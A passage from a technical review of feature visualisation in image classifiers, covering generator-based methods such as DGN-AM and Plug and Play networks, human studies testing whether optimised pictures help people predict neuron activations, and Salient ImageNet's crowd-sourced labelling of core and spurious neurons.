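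For some classes, the search never produced a picture of a whole object. Only 2 per cent of the training photographs for "school bus" show the complete bus in a standard view, compared with 31 per cent for "table lamp". Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views from five such classes into separate new classes and trained another network. The pictures for the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers, which suggests that the earlier fragments reflected the training photographs rather than a failure of the search.

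They also made pictures for the same output neuron at different points in a network's training. Early on, the pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and after about 300,000 training steps they showed the garment. The network seems to have relied first on a spurious feature and later on a core one, but the pictures alone cannot establish this because the generator had also learned from photographs of people by the sea.

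### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to give nearly the same picture wherever the search starts. For "cardoon", a plant like a thistle, it drew close-ups of one to three flowers on a green background. They resembled the nine photographs that most activate the neuron, although training photographs of cardoons vary much more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, changed the update to get more variety:

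new y = y + ε₁ × (gradient of log p(y)) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(class | G(y))) + noise

The first term moves the code towards codes typical of photographs of any kind. The second makes the classifier more confident in the target class. The third adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation ε₃ to each entry of the code.

The second term uses the logarithm of the class probability because the gradient of the probability contains the probability as a factor. At a starting probability of 0.001, that gradient would be a thousand times smaller than the gradient of the logarithm. The probability also takes rival classes into account, which the class score does not. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that a picture made to maximise the score for "hartebeest" is likely to also activate the neuron for "impala", a similar antelope.

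Nobody has a formula for p(y), the density of the codes of real photographs, but the update uses only the gradient of its logarithm, which can be estimated with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise. If R(y) is the cleaned-up version of y and the noise had variance σ², the gradient is approximately (R(y) − y)/σ². For example, suppose each code is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. For a noisy value of 2, the best estimate of the original is 2/1.01, or about 1.980. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 0.01 gives about −1.98, while the true gradient at 2 is −2.

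A separate autoencoder for codes did not improve the pictures much. Nguyen and colleagues did better by using the networks they already had. They generated the picture for y, ran it through AlexNet and used the resulting code as R(y). The generator produces natural-looking pictures even from rather unnatural codes, so this usually moves y towards a more typical code. Their best generator had been trained without added noise, so the formula applies to it only loosely.

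Without noise, the search stops when it reaches a peak. With noise of the right size, the code keeps moving and visits each region roughly in proportion to its total probability, so the pictures along the way are samples from the density. Suppose a neuron responds to both human and dog faces. The density is twice as high for human faces, but dog faces occupy a region four times as large. A search for the highest peak always ends at a human face, while a sampler draws dog faces twice as often as human faces.

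In practice the sampling is only approximate, because Nguyen and colleagues left out a correction step that exact sampling requires and set the three step sizes separately. Their best version used 10⁻⁵ for ε₁, 1 for ε₂ and 10⁻¹⁷ for ε₃. Noise that small is unlikely to explain why the pictures vary. When they removed the first term and kept the same noise, the chain of pictures changed much more slowly, so most of the extra variety seems to come from the learned prior on codes. But a large ε₁ made the pictures generic instead of typical of the class.

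The variety is useful for neurons that respond to several things. For a hidden neuron in AlexNet that earlier work had identified as a face detector, the method produced images of people, dogs and masks, as well as houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. The images generated for each class were still less varied than photographs, with an average similarity score of 0.23 within a class, against 0.10 for photographs. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59.6 per cent of the generated images, compared with 76.1 per cent of photographs.

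When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, the search still produced some pictures that scored highly for a caption even though people could not recognise anything in them.

### What the generator adds

*Feature Visualization* states the main objection to learned priors, which is that they give the most photorealistic pictures but may leave it unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues also warns that a powerful prior may make misleading pictures more likely.

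As a toy example, suppose a neuron's activation equals the percentage of the picture covered by yellow stripes. The generator's code has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 draws a bee on a flower, with stripes over 8 per cent of the picture. Raising the second by 1 draws a striped cloth in the background, with stripes over 3 per cent. The gradient for the code is then (8, 3). Starting from zero with a step size of 0.05, two steps bring the code to (0.8, 0.3) and the activation to 0.8 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.3.

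The picture is mostly a bee, with wings, legs and a flower. The generator draws these features together with the stripes, and the search never removes them because they neither raise nor lower the activation. In a search over pixels, the gradient is zero for the pixels where the wings would go, so no wings form.

This picture could mislead someone into thinking that the neuron detects whole bees or, because of the flower, that it responds to a spurious feature. A more realistic generator makes such mistakes harder to notice, and the same objection applies to the diffusion models that later replaced these generators.

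### Checks on the pictures

Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training networks on the 1,000 normal ImageNet classes plus 1,000 copies of those classes with altered photographs. For one network, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. For another, their colour channels were swapped, and for a third, they were blurred. The same generator as before produced cut-up, wrongly coloured or blurred pictures for the altered classes.

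The generator can therefore draw unnatural things when the classifier's neurons respond to them. But these networks had to distinguish each altered class from its normal version, so their output neurons had to respond to the alteration. The test does not cover details that don't affect a neuron's activation, such as the bee's wings, where nothing counteracts the generator's prior.

Another check is to compare the activations of generated pictures with those of real photographs. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) used the same generator with a search that needs no gradient. The search generates 20 pictures at a time and uses their activations to choose the next 20 codes. For AlexNet's "goldfish" neuron, it found a picture with an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. In most layers of the newer networks tested, the generated pictures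 also had higher activations than the best photograph, so a generator can find pictures that strongly activate a network's neurons even where the pictures look less clear.

A high activation shows that something in the picture drives the neuron, but not what it is. In the toy example, the bee would score higher than most photographs. Comparing pictures becomes informative when they differ in only one respect, such as a bee with and without stripes.

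Using several generators helps because they tend to produce different kinds of images. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared a DGN-AM-type generator, which produces mostly textures, with BigGAN, which produces photorealistic objects. When they used both to reproduce random photographs, BigGAN tended to produce objects whatever the target was. They then used the firing rates of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques to guide a search with each generator. For one neuron, BigGAN produced a bird-like animal on grass, which on its own might have led someone to label it a bird neuron. The other generator produced a brown curved surface that caused a similar firing rate, and the curve also appeared in the bird's neck.

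However, the agreement between generators was weak. Wang and Ponce mapped the parts of each picture that best predicted the firing rate. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same recording site and 0.004 for different sites. Comparing generators can suggest which parts matter but does not isolate them reliably. In every layer of the artificial networks they tested, including the one for object classes, the texture generator usually reached higher activations than the generator that made more realistic pictures.

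Running the search from several starting codes tests whether a detail is necessary to activate the neuron. Xiao and Kreiman ran it from ten sets of random codes and got different pictures with similar activations. A detail that appears in only some of the pictures is probably unnecessary, but one that appears in all of them may still come from the generator. For example, if a neuron responds to stripes and the generator always draws wings with stripes, every picture will contain wings.

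Searching for several different images that activate a neuron has a similar use and weakness. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image suggested that a neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. A search for several different images produced some without eyes, which suggested that the neuron detects fur texture instead, and photographs broadly confirmed this. Olah and colleagues warn that pushing images to differ can add unrelated details, including eyes.

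The most direct check is to remove part of the picture and measure the activation again. In the toy example, painting out the flower and the wings leaves the activation at 7.3, while painting the bee's body plain yellow reduces it to 0.9, which comes from the cloth. The result is less clear with a real network, because the painted area itself can change the activation.

In a case described in the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The generated pictures showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly. The new caption still mentioned a bird. As the generated pictures had suggested, the network had apparently learned to associate branches with birds, although the test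 could not show whether the association lay in the part that processes the image or the part that writes the sentence.

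## 2020 to 2026: do the pictures tell people what a neuron does?

Before 2020, the researchers who made a neuron's picture usually also judged what it showed. If a picture explains a neuron, other people should be able to use it to predict how the neuron responds to new photographs. Several experiments have since measured how well they can. Most used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which has no learned generator, so the results apply only indirectly to pictures made with one.

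### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs. For a given neuron in GoogLeNet, one photograph had one of the highest activations in the dataset and the other had one of the lowest. A neuron here means a whole grid of activations in a middle layer, averaged into one number. Participants also saw nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones, and had to pick the photograph that belonged with the high group. The reference images were either optimised pictures or other photographs.

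Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took the first test, which covered 45 neurons. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Optimised pictures raised it to 82 per cent, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant as a simple baseline, raised it to 92 per cent. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

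A second test, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

| Participants and reference images | Correct with optimised pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, nine high and nine low | 82% | 92% |
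| 23 people, one high | 64% | 73% |
| 23 people, nine high and nine low | 72% | 91% |
| 260 crowd workers, nine high and nine low | 65% | 84% |

Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons hand-picked for their clear pictures gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant. So neither inexperienced viewers nor an unlucky choice of neurons seems to explain the gap between pictures and photographs.

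### Why photographs did better

The participants had to classify photographs, which resembled the reference photographs more than the optimised pictures. To use an optimised picture, the viewer must first work out what a patch of repeated, oddly coloured texture would look like in an ordinary scene, and some participants found this exhausting. Borowski and colleagues accept that the task may seem to favour photographs, but reply that people mostly need explanations of how a network behaves on natural images.

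Photographs also have an advantage because they can lead people to the right choice even when those people misunderstand the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds only to sand, nine in ten of the photographs that activate it most also show a crab, and the photographs with the lowest activations show neither. Someone who wrongly concludes that the neuron detects crabs will choose correctly when a crab appears and guess when none does, for an expected accuracy of 95 per cent. That person would label the neuron as core for "fiddler crab" when it is spurious.

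People can therefore score highly on this task and still give the neuron the wrong label. A high score shows that they can recognise the kind of photograph that activates the neuron, but not that they know which part of the photograph matters. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not tell how they had done it.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

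In their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested more directly whether people knew what causes a neuron to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square, 90 pixels or 40 per cent of the image's width, covering a different place. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. For the sand neuron, they would have to know that covering the beach reduces the activation more than covering the crab.

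Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, which together covered 18 neurons:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. *Feature Visualization* had argued that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that only accompany them. If viewers could use that separation, they should have done better with optimised pictures than with photographs, but they did not.

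Without reference images, people could guess correctly from the photograph alone 60 per cent of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible was correct 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer region. People who saw the reference images scored only about four points higher than these rules.

The task may be part of the reason. The blurred photographs marked the patch that mattered most, yet they helped no more than the others. The two lead researchers, who had designed the test, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. A large square often covered several things, and for some photographs the two positions changed the activation by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for optimised pictures,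 but it could have missed a small one.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and neurons in larger networks might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for 84 randomly chosen neurons from each of nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The analysis used 76,000 responses that had passed attention checks.

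With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. Optimised pictures helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers did not test optimised pictures on vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to make them.

The networks included an adversarially robust ResNet-50, the kind of network that Singla and Feizi used to find core and spurious features. Its optimised pictures helped people substantially more than those of the standard ResNet-50, and significantly more than those of any other network except GoogLeNet. This supports using a robust network to make pictures, but photographs still helped far more.

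In all these trials, the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. For two of the networks, the 2023 study also used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with optimised pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the very highest activations form a separate group, which would have made the harder test unfair, and found that the activations tail off smoothly.

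This is a serious limitation for labelling neurons as core or spurious. A neuron also adds to a class score at ordinary activations, and Singla and Feizi judge its importance by its average contribution over a whole class. A description that fits only the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly may be wrong for most of the cases in which the neuron affects a prediction.

When the references were optimised pictures, people who felt sure of their answers were also not much more likely to be right about the neuron. More confident answers were more often correct for two networks at most, compared with almost every network when the references were photographs.

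### How much of the score comes from elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can pass the two-photograph test without learning what activates the neuron. They kept the low-activation references but replaced the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the neuron. If the low group is full of maize, for example, a participant can rule out the photograph of maize and choose the other one.

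Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, the two networks had scored 83 and 80 per cent. The ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer's is 27 points above its own, so their order reverses. The reversal is uncertain because each baseline could be off by about two points either way, and because subtracting the baselines assumes that the effects of elimination and real understanding add up. More importantly, part of every score in this kind of test may come from elimination. Colin and colleagues ran the control only with photographs, so it is unclear how much elimination contributed to the scores for optimised pictures.

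They then designed two tests in which participants could not find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. Both tests used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine top activating images and heatmaps for those images. In one test, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and in the other they described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

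Each click was scored by the clicked pixel's percentile in a heatmap of the new photograph, on a scale from 0 at the lowest value to 0.5 at the heatmap's average and 1 at the highest. If the average is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th, halfway between the average and the top, scores 0.75, and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. Random clicks would then average 0.40 rather than 0.5. This figure depends on how concentrated the heatmap is, so scores for different networks are a little harder to compare, even though the midpoint is fixed.

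The median score was 0.86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 0.71 and 0.80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored highest. DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, had the lowest score for clicks, although people were most confident in their descriptions of its features.

For labelling features as core or spurious, it is more useful to ask where a feature is active than which photograph activates it, because the location can distinguish the crab from the sand. But the participants saw pictures, photographs and heatmaps together, so the results do not show how much the MACO pictures helped. For many of the clicks, participants may have needed only the heatmaps.

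### Do optimised pictures take the same path through the network?

People might fail to learn from optimised pictures because the pictures are hard to read, or because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the second explanation in GoogLeNet. They optimised pictures for its class scores, because we know what these should respond to, and compared the activations the pictures produced in every layer with those produced by photographs.

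The comparison used rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same neurons most and the same neurons least. Geirhos and colleagues rescaled it so that two photographs of the same class typically score 1 and two photographs of different classes typically score 0. For example, if the typical correlations in some layer are 0.50 for the same class and 0.30 for different classes, and an optimised image of a cat has a correlation of 0.32 with photographs of cats, its rescaled similarity is (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

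The similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the layers. An optimised picture of a cat activated these layers about as differently from a photo of a cat as a photo of a pizza would. The similarity increased only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours, but it continued in layers thought to respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes photos, and recommend using the pictures to explore ideas, not to confirm them.

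That conclusion comes from one network, one way of making pictures, and class scores only. The network has fewer ways to produce the same activation in a neuron in an early layer. The finding still fits the human results, because it suggests that the pictures can raise a class score without activating most of the intermediate features that a photograph of the class would activate.

Passing this check would not make a picture trustworthy. Top activating images pass because they are photographs, but they can still leave unclear whether a neuron responds to the crab or the sand. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its optimised pictures misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

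### What the highest point cannot guarantee

Even a perfect search would find only the image with the highest activation, and perhaps the one with the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well a viewer who knows both images and their activations can predict the activation for any other image. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range, and they proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

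Two simple neurons show why. Let S be the amount of sand in a picture and C the amount of crab, each between 0 and 1.

| Picture | S | C | Neuron A: 0.9S + 0.1C | Neuron B: 0.1S + 0.9C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab on sand | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Empty beach | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Crab on bare ground | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bare ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons A and B both activate most for a crab on sand and least for bare ground, so a perfect optimised picture would be identical for both. The picture therefore couldn't show that neuron A is mainly a sand detector, and so spurious for "fiddler crab", while neuron B is mainly a crab detector, and so core.

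Under the stronger assumption that an activation is a straight-line function of a single number, its two extremes determine everything in between. With two or more inputs, as in the table, the extremes are not enough even if the function is straight-line. A known limit on how fast the activation can change narrows down the values in between only if the limit is small.

These results concern the worst case. Pictures could still be informative about most neurons in real networks, and the 82 per cent in the first experiment shows that some pictures are. But the results rule out a guarantee based on the picture alone, and according to Geirhos and colleagues the argument extends to top activating images. Making the pictures more realistic would not remove the problem, since the picture of the crab on sand could be photorealistic.

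### What a natural-looking picture would still have to pass

Researchers have been slow to test pictures made with generators on people. Most early experiments used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which has no learned generator. The MACO pictures tested in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) were also made without one. That test used the task with covered squares on the class scores of three networks. The user studies of DEXTER and EnergyDPS, two methods based on diffusion models, are exceptions.

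Many new methods still rely on the researchers' own judgement. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) optimised pictures for features inside an image generator and judged them by eye, arguing that there is no accepted measure of human interpretability. The pictures may have helped explain one feature, whose top activating images had no object or texture in common. The optimised pictures consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and when the researchers looked at the top activating images again, they found that all were composed along that diagonal. Nobody tested whether people who had seen only the optimised pictures could predict the feature's activation, which would show whether the diagonal was more than a plausible reading.

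Realistic pictures still need such a test. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned generators out of their comparison because a generator trained on photographs will score well on measures of similarity to photographs, whatever the neuron responds to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues warn in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that staying too close to natural images can produce generic pictures that hardly activate the feature. They also warn that steering a generator with a written prompt loses whatever about the feature is hard to put into words.

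A natural-looking picture should therefore activate the neuron about as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. It should also activate similar neurons in the earlier layers, although a good generator may pass this check just by drawing realistic objects. A harder requirement is that the picture should help people predict the neuron's response better than top activating images do, including for photographs with moderate activations.

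The choice of photographs for that test matters most. In experiments since 2020, people have mostly had to tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one. For neurons A and B, that would mean comparing a crab on sand with bare ground. Both neurons respond more strongly to the crab on sand, so this pair cannot show how they differ. An empty beach and a crab on bare ground would show the difference, because a viewer could choose correctly only by knowing whether the neuron responds mainly to the sand or to the crab.

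## 2021 to 2022: crowd workers label neurons as core or spurious

For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers photographs, heatmaps and optimised pictures for the same neuron. The workers decided whether the thing that activates the neuron is part of the object the class is named after, whereas participants in the earlier experiments had to predict activations. Researchers have since used the labels to test classifiers, retrain them and sort photographs.

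### Why the neurons come from a robust network

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss that remains after the worst small change to each photograph. It looks for the weights that minimise the average, over photographs x with labels y, of

max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

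where ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change to the pixel values. For each photograph, the computer first follows the gradient to find a change within the limit ε that raises the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph.

Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 trained this way with ε = 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 values, alters each by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two brightness steps. This is almost the same size as the invisible change that raised the linear neuron's activation by 15 earlier. A class score that jumped so easily would produce a high loss, so training pushes the weights away from patterns that allow such jumps.

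Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that this also makes single neurons easier to visualise. They maximised last-layer neurons of a robust ResNet-50 with no penalty, blurring or generator. This produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and a given neuron produced the same pattern whether the search started from noise or from a photograph. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. With a standard network, the result often looked like the starting image or contained unrecognisable patterns. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast for networks trained with a version of the procedure that takes less compute.

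Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior that acts during training instead of during the search. This avoids the main objection to generators, because whatever appears in the picture comes from the network. But the picture explains a robust network, and most people use standard networks, which are more accurate.

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a way around this in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They used the robust network's neurons to detect things in the photographs, rather than examining the robust network itself. A label then identifies a cue that a standard network could have learned, and a separate test is needed to show whether it did.

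### Choosing five neurons per class

Singla, Nushi and colleagues used these detectors to explain errors. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31 per cent of the purse photographs, but 42 per cent of those in which one neuron had a low activation. The pictures suggested that the neuron detects buckles. This approach can find a cue only if it is linked to errors, so it would miss a network's use of backgrounds if they allowed it to recognise every photograph of a class.

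Singla and Feizi therefore chose each class's top five neurons by their average contribution to the class score:

importance of neuron j for class i = (mean activation of j over the photographs that the robust network assigns to i) × (weight from j to i)

The table shows this calculation for the claw and sand neurons of the toy network. It uses the same weights as before and three invented photographs that the network classifies as "fiddler crab".

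| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Mean activation | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw neuron | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Sand neuron | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The sand neuron ranks higher although its weight is about half as large, because the photographs contain so much sand.

Activations in this layer are never negative, so a neuron with a negative weight has an importance of zero or less and is unlikely to reach the top five, even if its absence matters a great deal. The formula also leaves out the scores of other classes. If the sand neuron added 2.8 to every class score, it would still rank first for "fiddler crab" but would have no effect on the probabilities.

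### What the workers saw and how they voted

Each task covered one neuron and one class. One panel showed the five images for the class that most activated the neuron, with their heatmaps (called "highlighted visual attributes") and feature attacks (called "amplified visual attributes") below. The other panel showed the class's name, a dictionary definition, a broader category such as "invertebrates", links to Wikipedia and three photographs of the object.

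The workers chose whether the highlighted region showed part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The form gave examples for each answer: a cat's whiskers are part of the main object, graffiti on a freight car is a separate object, and water is the background of an albatross. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a reason. Singla and Feizi rejected short, generic reasons.

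Five workers judged each pair of neuron and class. The neuron counted as spurious for that class if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows a close vote for the Alpine ibex, a wild goat. Two workers chose the main object, and one of them wrote that the focus was on the leg and head. Two others chose the background and one chose a separate object, and two of these three described a mountain. The neuron therefore counted as spurious for the ibex by three votes to two.

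A majority vote of five workers is more reliable than one worker only if the workers make different mistakes. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. Even a 6 per cent error rate would matter, because core features are much more common than spurious ones. Among 4,400 pairs that are really core, it would produce about 250 false "spurious" labels. If all five workers misread the same heatmap, voting does not help. Other researchers later found nearly identical neurons with opposite labels.

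### How a feature attack separates a cougar from wires

The heatmap is the neuron's 7 by 7 grid of values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the photograph. Each value covers a square of about 32 by 32 pixels. When a cougar stands behind wires, most squares that contain a wire also contain fur, so the heatmap marks both.

A feature attack starts from the photograph and follows the neuron's gradient, which has a separate entry for every pixel value. Singla and Feizi took 25 steps of size 40 and allowed a total change of up to 500, far more than the limit of 3 used in training, and the changes are easy to see. The attack made the wires in the cougar photograph stronger, so the neuron is spurious for "cougar". In a similar example with monkeys from Singla, Nushi and colleagues, the heatmaps fell on the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third,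 but the attack amplified limbs and tails in all of them.

The attack cannot always show what a neuron detects, because some neurons respond to more than one thing. Singla, Nushi and colleagues asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to describe two sets of neurons each, and ten could describe both. The other four had trouble with neurons that combined two concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how a neuron's activation related to what they saw.

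Most workers seem to have relied on the heatmaps. In the reasons they gave for Salient ImageNet, the word "highlighted" appears more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times, partly because the form told them to ignore the feature attacks unless the highlighted region covered several objects. In the earlier study by Singla, Nushi and colleagues, workers could say which view was most useful. Of 5,971 answers, 43 per cent named the heatmaps, 18 per cent the feature attacks and 32 per cent both. Augustin and colleagues later used diffusion models to redraw some of the same neurons.

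### How many neurons were spurious

The first study covered 232 classes, chosen because a standard or a robust ResNet-50 was especially accurate or inaccurate on them. Workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs (14 per cent) as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious neuron. They labelled all five neurons as spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

Singla and colleagues extended the study to all 1,000 classes, with 137 workers who completed about 140 tasks each. The 630 spurious pairs, 13 per cent of the total, are across 357 classes. In 15 of these classes, all five neurons are spurious.

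A class with no neurons labelled spurious may still have spurious cues. In the first study, spurious neurons were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so workers would probably have found more if they had labelled more neurons per class. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 64 per cent of the spurious neurons are also core for some other class.

### Do the labels hold for other photographs?

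The workers had seen only five photographs per neuron, and a label can be applied to more photographs only if the neuron responds to the same thing in them. To test this, Singla and Feizi took, for each of the 160 spurious pairs, the 65 photographs of the class with the highest activations, about 5 per cent of the class. In a new task, they showed workers the top five and bottom five of the 65 and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. For 152 pairs, or 95 per cent, most workers answered yes.

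Singla and colleagues made the check harder by using the top 260 photographs, or 20 per cent of the class, and showing 15 of them in three groups. This time 96.48 per cent of the core pairs passed, but only 86.83 per cent of the spurious pairs did. Spurious neurons may be less consistent because their heatmaps can fall on the object's surroundings, which vary more than the object does.

Both checks test whether the heatmaps agree with each other. A neuron with the wrong label could pass if the workers misread all its photographs in the same way. The checks also do not cover the other 80 per cent of a class, where activations are lower.

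### The noise test and what it assumes

With heatmaps for thousands of photographs, Singla and Feizi could test whether standard networks depend on the labelled regions. They changed each photograph x to

x + σ(z × m)

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, m is the heatmap's value at each pixel, and σ sets the strength, usually 0.25. A pixel with a heatmap value of 1 gets the full noise and one with a value of 0.2 gets a fifth of it. They preferred noise to black patches because the networks had never seen photographs with holes, which might have reduced accuracy by themselves.

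Other classes resembled the drake, for which noise on the water did far more damage than noise on the bird. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by 20 points more than noise on at least one core region. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. Averaged over the classes, the four standard networks tested lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two.

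The comparison is fair only if both kinds of region receive similar amounts of noise. When Singla and Feizi equalised the total noise, the drake result held, but the house finch result reversed. Noise on a core region then caused a drop of 60 points, against 25 for a spurious region. The order also reversed for the coucal and the jacamar. The house finch, coucal and jacamar were among the classes selected to show strong dependence on spurious cues.

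The test also depends on heatmaps covering the feature and little else, but the grid is too coarse for that, as the cougar showed. Noise meant for the water reaches the edges of the duck, and noise meant for the duck may miss part of it. Singla and colleagues also point out that the two averages came from different photographs and classes, since 985 classes have a core neuron but only 357 have a spurious one.

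They repaired the test by using only photographs with a core heatmap. They combined the heatmaps of the core neurons, widened the result by about 30 pixels in every direction, and treated everything outside it as spurious. They also introduced a score called relative core sensitivity, because a network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls. Let A be the accuracy with noise outside the core, B the accuracy with noise on the core, and m their average. The score is

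(A − B) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. For a standard ResNet-50, A is 0.845 and B is 0.576, so m is about 0.71. The gap is 0.269, the largest possible gap is 0.579, and the score is 0.46. Four of the 42 networks they tested show the range:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
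|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3) | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 87.6% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on images with captions | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

All 42 networks lost more accuracy from noise on the core regions than from noise on the spurious ones, so the earlier finding of no difference depended on how the test defined the regions. The new version has its own bias, because widening the core also increases the amount of noise it receives. Transformers scored 0.23 on average, lower than the 0.41 for convolutional networks. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Adversarially trained ResNets, the kind of network that supplied the labelled neurons, therefore seem to depend somewhat more on spurious regions than ordinary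 ResNets do.

Wang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the noise test, later criticised it because noisy photographs are unnatural, the results change with the strength of the noise, and some newer networks are trained with noise, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable. For example, adding noise to one background region made the ResNet-50 miss 16 more of the 65 fiddler crab photographs, CLIP ViT-B/32 miss 40 more, and the ordinary ViT-B/32 miss only four more. These numbers may reflect how much each network uses the background, how well it tolerates noise, or both.

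Adding noise to a region also tests only whether a network needs that region, not whether the region alone is enough for a prediction. For "gondola", adding noise to the region of one spurious neuron reduced the number of photographs the ResNet-50 classified correctly by only one out of 65. Yet *Corner Cases* (2025) lists gondola among the classes that pretrained networks tend to recognise even after the object has been replaced with background. A network can therefore recognise a gondola without the surroundings when the boat is visible, and still predict "gondola" from the surroundings alone.

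### Training a network to ignore the surroundings

Besides testing networks, Singla and colleagues used the heatmaps to train them. Their objective, Core Risk Minimization, is to minimise the average of

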